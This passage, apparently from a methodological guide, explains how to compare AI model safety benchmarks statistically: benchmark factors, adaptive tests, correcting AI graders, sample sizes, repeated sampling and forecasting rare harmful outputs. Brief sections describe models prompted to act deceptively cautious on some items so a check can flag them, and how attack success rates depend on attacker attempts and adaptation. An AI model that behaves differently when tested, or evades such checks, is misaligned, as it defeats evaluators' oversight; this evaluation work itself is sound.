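OR-Bench-Hard tests whether AI models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. If model A refuses more harmful requests than model B but also more harmless ones, or is stricter but less truthful, the data do not determine which is safer. Someone has to decide how much each quality matters. An unweighted average of benchmark scores gives extra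 weight to qualities that several benchmarks measure, even if those qualities do not matter more.

The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. One statistical criterion favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding of at least two factors robust. The factors also coincide with the types of grader. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither falls under the refusal strictness factor, whose benchmarks were all graded by language models. Differences between graders may therefore explain some of the separation between factors. The researchers also caution that their names for the factors summarize patterns and do not necessarily refer to validated constructs.

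Counting related AI models separately can also exaggerate the evidence. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that 1,000 AI models on a general-knowledge leaderboard represented only 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper considers this harmless for estimating item difficulty, but not for results that count each AI model as a separate observation. The 192 AI models in the safety study include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the correlations between benchmarks are probably less certain than they would be with 134 independent AI models.

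### Ten items instead of hundreds

An adaptive test chooses different items for each AI model:

1. Start with a guess of the AI model's ability, such as the average.
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Update the ability from its response.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the budget runs out.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of the AI models and tested the method on the rest, over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, while saving 97% to 99% of the cost of running the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

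The researchers also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. The test for refusal strictness had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random items. If the errors for two AI models are independent, the typical error of their difference is about 6.6 points, more than twice the gap between A and B. A short test might detect a large change during training, but it couldn't reliably distinguish two models this close together.

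Spagliardi and colleagues judged short tests by how well they reproduced the ranking of ten held-out AI models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 achieved a rank correlation of 0.91. However, a short test could swap first with second place, third with fourth and so on, leaving all ten models one place off, and still achieve a correlation of 0.94.

The savings also varied between benchmarks. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection, which seems to conflict with the gains that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report. The two studies used different AI models and measures of success, so the benefit on HarmBench may depend on either.

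Item response theory can also flag unusual patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told AI models to be extremely cautious on only some items. Their check flagged at least 80% of these runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary AI models. When the instruction applied to every item, the check flagged only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious AI model looks like an ordinary strict one. All the deception came from prompts, so the results don't show that the check would catch an AI model trained to evade it.

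### What the chosen items can miss

Items that separated past AI models may not reveal how a new one fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the AI models got the same result. If A has a new weakness on such items, a test built this way cannot find it. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that their item parameters depend on the AI models they tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items. Both studies held out AI models at random, so the held-out ones came from the same generations as the others. Calibrating on older AI models and testing on newer ones would be a harder and more relevant trial.

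Information also doesn't measure harm or frequency. An item that gets an unsafe response 1% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth of the information of an equally discriminating item at 50%. An adaptive test would select the second item over the first, even if the second asked for a rude joke and the first asked for help with a biological weapon. A developer who uses an adaptive test should still run every item in the most dangerous categories, along with a random sample of the rest.

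The parameter estimates can reflect chance. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of the AI models to choose the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding priors that pulled extreme values back raised this to 68%.

### When paired averages are enough

A and B answered the same 400 items, and the developer wants to know the overall difference. The paired average with a clustered standard error estimates this difference directly in percentage points, without assuming anything about the shape of the item effects. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise recommend running the full benchmark for a one-off evaluation, because fitting their model adds assumptions and may not be worth the effort. There is also a practical drawback, since HiBayES's *Getting Started* warns that the software is still in development and tells users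 to expect bugs.

A joint model is worth the extra work when AI models have answered different items. Suppose the developer had tested ten older versions, each on a different random 100 of the 400 items. A version might have a low unsafe rate only because it drew easy items, and a GLMM could adjust for that by using the other versions' results. A GLMM would also help to estimate rates for many small categories. If every AI model answered the same items, the analyst can check the GLMM against the paired average. Once the GLMM's estimate is converted to a difference in unsafe rates, the two should nearly agree. If the GLMM's interval is much narrower, the analyst should be able to say which assumption made it so.

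## Can the grader change which model looks safer?

A's 24 unsafe responses and B's 36 are the responses that a grader marked unsafe, and every analysis so far has assumed that the grader was right. Two numbers describe how often a grader is right. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it marks unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it marks safe. Together with the true unsafe rate, they determine the rate that the developer observes:

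observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose models A and B each respond unsafely 6% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of each model's unsafe responses. The grader also wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses and 5% of B's, perhaps because B discusses a danger at length before declining to help.

A: 0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 7.3%

B: 0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 10.1%

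Model A looks 2.8 percentage points safer, although the models are equally safe. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in this false difference. If each model answered its own set of independent items, the 95% interval for the difference would be −6.7 to +1.1 points with 400 items, −4.1 to −1.6 with 4,000 and −3.2 to −2.4 with 40,000.

Small false-alarm rates matter this much because most responses are safe. A one-point change in specificity changes the observed rate by 0.94 points, while a one-point change in sensitivity changes it by only 0.06. Nearly half of the responses the grader flags for B are safe.

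A grader that makes the same mistakes on both models does less damage:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor in brackets is Youden's index, J. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.85, so a true difference of 3 points appears as 2.55 points. Sampling error aside, the order of the models can change only if the grader does worse than chance or if its error rates differ between the models. The error rates could differ because the models write in different styles. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, cites an experiment by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in the style of responses raised a grader's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points.

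### Twelve prompts for one grader

Zhang's own experiment varied the grader's instructions. Six models each gave one response to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses with 12 prompts, which all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The grader had to judge each response either claim by claim or as a whole, with or without an expert persona, and Zhang wrote three versions of the prompt for each of these four combinations.

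DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same responses. Rewording the prompt while keeping the same method and persona changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. Averaged over the six models, the largest range from rewording alone was 10.8 points, compared with 13.4 across all 12 prompts. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

The order of the models changed little across the 12 prompts. DeepSeek had the highest rate with every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. Only two pairs swapped places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than GLM-5 with nine prompts, tied with one and did worse with two, and it did worse than Kimi K2.5 with all but one. Sonnet was also the grader, so it judged its own responses, but the experiment can't show whether that affected its position. Zhang reports that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet flipped in 83.6% of resampled datasets.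 That figure counts a flip whenever any two prompts give different orders, which is likely for models this close.

The size of the differences was much less stable than the order of the models. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was 10.1 points with one prompt and 32.3 with another, so a developer testing for non-inferiority could reach opposite conclusions with two reasonable prompts.

Much of the variation came from copyright requests. The harmful rate on the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across grading prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. A developer testing for fraud or weapons might therefore see a much smaller effect. Zhang couldn't determine which prompt was most accurate without human grades.

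### A safety gain that depends on the grader

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, published in July 2026, compared AI graders with people. Four models each answered 300 medical questions, many with key information removed, under both a standard prompt and one that told the model to list missing evidence and avoid a definite answer when the evidence was insufficient. Overconfident answers counted as unsafe.

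With GPT-5.4-nano as the grader, the second prompt reduced the unsafe rate from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same responses, the drop was 13.1 points. The prompt helped overall under both graders, but in an exploratory test with contradictory evidence, it seemed to make Gemini 3.5 Flash less safe when GPT-5.4-nano graded the responses and safer when Sonnet did.

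Three physicians then reviewed 72 responses without seeing the AI grades, and could judge 66 of them. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six responses that the majority judged unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of those judged safe, a specificity of 0.55. In another set, two physicians could judge 46 of the responses that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46. The study excluded that set's grades from the third physician, who had marked 88% of the responses unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

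The study compared prompts rather than models, but the graders' disagreement also depended on the model being graded. The unsafe rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 54 points higher when GPT-5.4-nano graded the responses than when Sonnet did, while the rate for Grok 4.3 was 4.7 points higher. Changing the grader would therefore change the gap between Gemini's and Grok's unsafe rates by about 49 points.

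### Correcting the rates

To measure the grader's mistakes, the developer can ask people to grade a random subsample of each model's responses without seeing the AI grades. Solving the first formula for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. The correction requires a grader that beats chance. If the grader in the invented example has the error rates given above, the correction lowers A's observed rate from 6% to 4.5% and B's from 9% to 4.7%, which removes nearly all of A's advantage.

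The correction widens the interval, because the subsample gives only estimates of sensitivity and specificity:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/u + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/v ) / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the observed rate on n responses, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. Human graders judged u responses in the subsample unsafe and v safe. The two added terms account for uncertainty about the grader, and dividing by J, which is less than 1, magnifies the whole expression. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded responses and 200 human grades, intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

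Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades differently:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the other responses − grader's rate on the subsample)

Suppose people grade 200 further responses from B and find 4.5% unsafe, while the AI grader flags 8% of the same 200. The AI grader flagged 9% of the original 400, so those seem slightly worse than the 200. The original method sets λ to 1, which adds the full difference between the AI grader's two rates, so the estimate is 4.5 + (9 − 8), or 5.5%.

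A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI grader. If the subsample is random, setting λ to 1/J gives exactly the same estimate as the correction using sensitivity and specificity.

The next table shows the results the developer could expect from human grading of 200 more responses per model if the grader's error rates are those given above. For simplicity, the calculation treats all responses as independent and ignores pairing.

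| Method | λ for A and B | A minus B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader alone, uncorrected | none | −3.0 points | 1.9 points | −6.6 to +0.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.14 and 1.18 | −0.2 | 3.1 | −6.2 to +5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | −0.2 | 2.7 | −5.4 to +5.1 |
| People alone | 0 | −0.2 | 2.1 | −4.3 to +4.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.45 and 0.31 | −0.2 | 1.7 | −3.5 to +3.2 |

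Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. With this correction, adding the 800 AI grades gives a less precise estimate than using the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven AI graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the same number of human grades. PPI++ avoids this problem by relying on the AI grades only as far as they improve precision.

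Another advantage of correcting by sensitivity and specificity is that the human-graded set can have a different share of unsafe responses from the full sample. A random 200 responses would include only about nine unsafe ones, so the developer might prefer to have people grade a set in which half are unsafe. The AI grader would flag 47.5% of such a set from B. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 would then estimate B's unsafe rate as 50 + (9 − 47.5), or 11.5%, while correcting by sensitivity and specificity would still give 4.7%. This correction requires only that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, so the developer must not pick responses because the grader flagged them.

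The medical study shows how that requirement can fail. With a specificity of 0.55, the grader should flag at least 45% of any set of responses, yet GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% under the second prompt. The corrected rate would be (0.247 − 0.45) / 0.55, an impossible −37%. The physicians had reviewed a set chosen to contain more unsafe answers, and the grader evidently raised more false alarms on it than on the main data.

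### Why each model needs its own human grades

A developer could save money by measuring the grader's error rates on one model and using them to correct both models' results. In the invented example, using B's specificity for both models would give corrected rates of 1.2% for A and 4.7% for B, widening the false gap from 3 percentage points to 3.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger errors with real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The AI grader, Mistral Large, was poor at judging Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) and barely better than chance on Gemma's (J = 0.09).

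| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction moved the estimate further in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference, so even separate human grades can't fully correct for a grader this poor.

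Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. Even when the interval for that difference includes zero, applying the same correction to both models may still mislead. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. These tests measured capability, and the same grader might be better or worse at recognising unsafe responses.

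### More items or more human raters?

People also disagree about what is unsafe, so the developer has to decide how many people should grade each response. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated this choice using data in which many people had rated each item. They generated human ratings and the outputs of two models, one deliberately made worse, then looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect the difference at the 5% significance level.

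The best way to divide ratings between more items and more ratings per item depended on the measure. With data on the safety of chatbot conversations, scoring each model by its agreement with the majority vote required 1,000 ratings, one per item. Comparing the whole spread of opinion required 500, spread over about six items with 80 ratings each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise that capturing disagreement often takes more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five.

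An average unsafe rate calls for breadth. With N items and K ratings per item, its variance is:

variance = item variance / N + rater variance / (N × K)

With a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so only the first term can change, and it is smallest with one rating per item. More ratings per item make sense if the developer wants to know which responses people disagree about, or whether one group of people finds a model less safe than others do.

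The formula assumes that each rating comes from a different person, but one strict rater may grade hundreds of items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. For social media comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, detecting a difference on the same measure took 5,000 ratings at 40 per item, with or without the adjustment for raters, compared with 1,000 at one per item in the earlier study. The exact numbers therefore depend heavily on how the simulation works. In both studies, the models had to reproduce human ratings, rather than give responses for people to grade.

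A developer can have each rater grade both models' responses to the same items, without knowing which model wrote which. A rater who is equally strict with both models then has much less effect on the measured difference between them.

### When are attack success rates comparable?

Accurate grades can't fix a comparison if evaluators gave the two models different tests. This often matters for attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an unsafe response. Two such rates are comparable only if the evaluators tested both models against the same threat and defined success the same way.

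The threat includes how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently 3% of the time against model A and 6% of the time against model B. If A's evaluator allows 30 attempts per request and B's allows 10, the attack success rates are 60% for A and 46% for B. A looks less safe, although each attempt is half as likely to succeed against it. The attacker's knowledge and access matter too. An attack developed against B may fail on A only because nobody adapted it to A.

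The definition of a successful attack can also reverse which model looks safer. One evaluator may count any response that isn't a refusal, while another counts only specific, usable help. A model that answers vaguely would do badly under the first definition and well under the second. Even the same AI grader may apply a definition differently to the two models, because attacks can change the form of the responses. Zhang cites work by Schwinn and colleagues in which graders did little better than guessing on such responses.

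Evaluators also have to decide what it means to test both models against the same threat. They can send both models an identical list of prompts, which compares the models' resistance to that list. To compare resistance to an attacker who adapts, they can instead give the attacker the same time, access and number of attempts against each model. One model could do better on the first test and worse on the second, and the second is more relevant if the developer expects attackers to adapt.

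## How many items and answers are needed?

Even with accurate grades, 100 scenarios in four wordings are too few to show whether A is safer than B. The developer could have known this in advance by calculating the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. If A's true unsafe rate is 3 percentage points lower than B's, this test has only a 27% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 400 independent items, the power would be 57%.

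The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. For the developer's test, it is 6.2 percentage points. B's unsafe rate is 9%, so A's would have to be below 3% for the developer to be likely to get a significant result.

When power is low, significant results also overestimate the true difference. The standard error is 2.23 points, so a difference must reach 4.4 points to be significant. If the true difference is 3 points, every significant result in A's favour is at least 45% too large.

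### The sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent items that a paired comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.96 for a false positive rate of 5% |
| z₂ | 0.84 for 80% power, or 1.28 for 90% |
| ω² | How much the gap between the two models' chances of failing varies from item to item |
| σ_A², σ_B² | The luck of a single try: the variance of one model's answers to the same item, averaged over items |
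| K_A, K_B | Answers per item from each model |
| δ | The true difference to detect |

The formula adds two z values, one for significance and one for power. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 from zero. Because the formula squares δ, halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of items needed.

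Miller's example sets the luck terms to zero, ω² to 1/9 and δ to 3 points, which gives 969 items, and he suggests that new evals should have at least 1,000. But the 1/9 comes from the slip in his worked example of pairing, and the correct value of 1/12 gives 727 items.

When A and B each give one answer per item, the middle bracket is the variance of the paired difference. This variance equals the share of items on which the models disagree minus the square of the mean difference, or 0.08 − 0.03² = 0.0791. The developer needs about 690 independent items to detect a difference of 3 points. If each scenario has four wordings and the design effect is 2.5, the developer needs about 1,725 items, or about 430 scenarios.

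| True difference | Independent items | Scenarios in four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 170 | 105 |
| 3 points | 690 | 430 |
| 2 points | 1,560 | 980 |
| 1 point | 6,270 | 3,920 |

If the two models were equally safe, a test of roughly the size given in the last row would also show non-inferiority with a margin of 1 point, at the stricter significance level that medical regulators use.

The developer should enter the smallest difference that would matter to its decision, even if an earlier test found a larger one. The other inputs must come from earlier data, so the answer is approximate. The 8% disagreement rate is based on 32 items, and across its 95% interval the requirement ranges from about 460 to 920 independent items. If the developer runs a pilot to estimate the variances, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, so that the pilot captures the resemblance between wordings.

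### What repeated answers can and cannot do

Asking each model the same item several times reduces the luck terms in the formula but leaves ω² unchanged. How much this helps depends on how the total of 0.0791 is split between the luck terms and ω², and one answer per item is not enough to determine the split. Two very different patterns fit the results for A and B. In the first, each model always answers a given item the same way. In the second, A has a 60% chance of failing each of 40 items, B has a 60% chance of failing each of those 40 and 20 others, and neither ever fails the rest. The second pattern would produce about 14 items that both models fail, 10 that only A fails and 22 that only B fails, as in the data.

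| Answers per item | Items needed, first pattern | Items needed, second pattern | Total answers per model, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 673 | 673 |
| 2 | 690 | 411 | 822 |
| 5 | 690 | 254 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 690 | 202 | 2,020 |
| Unlimited | 690 | 150 | Unlimited |

Collecting repeated answers to the same item doesn't help in the first pattern. In the second, it cuts the number of items needed by more than three quarters but raises the total number of answers. If new items take no effort to obtain, it is always best to spread a fixed number of answers over as many items as possible, with one answer per item.

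Miller illustrates the ceiling with a single model whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the luck of one try adds 1/6. Relative to one answer per item, K answers leave this share of the variance:

remaining share = (1 + 2/K) / 3

Compared with one answer per item, two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. No number of answers can remove more than two thirds, which would shorten the confidence interval by 42%.

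Repeats may reduce uncertainty less for real models. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model's five attempts all had the same result on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have shortened the interval for the median model's score by 14%, and for the most variable model's by 23%. Pooling the five runs as if they were independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems.

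New problems are not free, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the best number of answers per item when costs differ:

best K = √( (luck variance × cost of an item) / (item variance × cost of an answer) )

On their benchmark, repeated answers become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five answers per problem are ideal only if it costs about 88 times as much. For a comparison of A and B, the variances are those of the paired difference, and the cost of an answer is the combined cost of one from each model. If a new item costs ten times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per item is about six under the second pattern and only one under the first. A pilot with two or three answers per item would give the developer a reasonable idea of which pattern is closer to the truth.

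Repeats generally help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because luck makes up more of the variance that remains after pairing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that luck typically contributes more to the error of a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference must typically reach 8 points to be significant with pairing alone, but only 2 to 4 points when answers are also averaged over repeats. These are capability results, and repeats may help less on a safety test where both models refuse nearly everything.

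### New scenarios, new wordings or repeats?

Suppose the developer can collect another 400 answers from each model. The standard errors below are for the moderate clustering used throughout, an intraclass correlation of 0.5 for the paired differences.

| Use of the extra answers | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 scenarios in four wordings) | 2.23 points | 6.2 points |
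| A second answer to every item | 2.11 to 2.23 | 5.9 to 6.2 |
| Four more wordings of each scenario | 2.11 | 5.9 |
| 100 new scenarios in four wordings | 1.57 | 4.4 |
| 400 new scenarios in one wording | 1.32 | 3.7 |

A second answer to the same wording is at most as useful as an answer to a new wording, because it averages out only the random variation between answers, while a new wording also averages out the effect of the wording. New scenarios help far more than either, and are the best choice unless they are very expensive, the differences between scenarios are small, or the developer has run out of them.

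*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets similar priorities for MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its method adds new items first, then new wordings once the items run out. The number of repeats can also vary from task to task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) allocated 1,100 answers per model configuration this way on a programming benchmark, and the median interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling.

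### Why not set the temperature to zero?

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each word fragment. At zero, the model always picks the most probable fragment, which seems to remove random variation in its answers without the need for repeated tries. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the developer wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

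Lowering the temperature may only move variance from within items to between items. In Miller's uniform case, if the answer is a single word, true or false, then at temperature zero the model always succeeds on items where its chance of success was above 50% and always fails on the rest. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for one answer per item at ordinary temperature. The interval is therefore no narrower, and sampling more answers per item can no longer narrow it.

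Using temperature zero can also change the estimate itself. If A had a 6% chance of failing each item, and a single choice of word decided each outcome, its unsafe rate at temperature zero would be 0%. In the second pattern above, where A fails 40 items 60% of the time, it would fail all 40 and its rate would be 10%. B's rate would be 15%, so the gap between the models would grow from 3 points to 5. Averaging over repeated answers at the temperature users get does not change the expected rate.

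Nor does temperature zero guarantee identical answers, since hardware and software can still introduce small variations.

### Prompts that looked safe on three tries

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts, which covered 18 categories of risk. Each model answered every prompt three times in a shallow test and 100 times in a deep one, always at temperature zero, and an AI grader labelled the answers. In the shallow test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the deep test, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can substantially understate the risk in operation.

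More repeats can't explain most of that contrast, because they make an average rate more precise without changing its expected value. Scoring explains part of it, since the shallow score gave half credit to an answer that did no clear harm but failed to refuse explicitly, while the deep test counted it as a full failure. But even with the shallow scoring, the deep results are about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's result is about six standard errors below 0.978, too far to be due to chance, so the two stages probably differed in some other way.

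The results also depend heavily on how failure is defined. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma's failure rate was 5.4% and GPT-OSS's was 1.3%. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature zero were incoherent text, and its overall failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% when the temperature rose to 0.8. A developer who tested only at zero would have overestimated its failure rate at 0.8.

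Repeating prompts does reveal which ones sometimes fail. A prompt with a 2% chance of an unsafe answer passes three tries 94% of the time, but 100 tries only 13% of the time. For every model, Broadwater found fewer prompts with no recorded failures in the deep test. Occasional failures matter if a user or attacker can ask again until the model complies.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers at temperature 1, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request.

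Grading errors could produce much of such an increase. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of the requests after 10,000 tries at each. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders are fallible. With this many answers per request, the developer would need people to check the flagged ones.

### When a model never fails the test

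Suppose A gives no unsafe answer to 400 independent items. Its true unsafe rate p could still be above zero, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all n independent test items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its unsafe rate is about 3/n. With 400 independent items, the bound is 0.75%. If the 400 items are instead 100 scenarios in four wordings each, and the four wordings always pass or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent observations and the bound is 3%. To show that the unsafe rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent items without a failure.

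Two models with no recorded failures cannot be ranked. If A and B both pass all 400 items, either could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 0.75%, and McNemar's test cannot separate them because it uses only the items on which they disagree, and there are none. If A's true rate is 0.5%, B's is 0.05%, and their failures are unrelated, there is an 11% chance that both pass every item, even though A is ten times as likely to fail. If B instead passes 4,000 items while A passes 400, B's upper bound is ten times lower because its test was larger, and the developer still has no evidence that B is safer.

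Ranking models with low unsafe rates takes very large tests, even when some failures appear. The developer would need about 23,500 independent items to distinguish an unsafe rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with 80% power, if the models' failures were unrelated.

### Forecasting rare failures

At deployment scale, rare failures become likely. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate such risks from a test with no recorded failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries:

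1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, so the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 1 in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of 1 in 10. This extrapolation is based on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three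 patterns. The method assumes one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries per topic. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first result, the 28% that were not within a factor of 10 missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

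These results depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the deployment queries, which will not hold if attackers adapt to the model or users find new purposes for it. A fit to ten points is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and Jones and colleagues give no intervals for their forecasts. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six.

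Most of the experiments also used a proxy, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so the proxy can be far below the true risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though they had chosen larger probabilities, which are easier to measure.

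Angell and colleagues replace the proxy with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the model's weights. The estimates also varied widely with the wording of a request. Among 25 paraphrases of one harmful request, none designed as an attack, the riskiest raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

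They then used some of the rewrites to forecast the worst case among the others, and report that the predictions were reliable. This was an easy test because the second set was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and nearly every request had rewrites in both sets.

Other methods are designed for even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which plain sampling can't estimate without an impractical number of samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models consume extreme amounts of resources, without access to their weights.

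A forecast that is often off by a factor of 10 can rank two models only if their risks differ by more than that. In a related test, Jones and colleagues forecast which of two query-writing models would find the more dangerous query for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

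## Does a measured difference hold in a new deployment?

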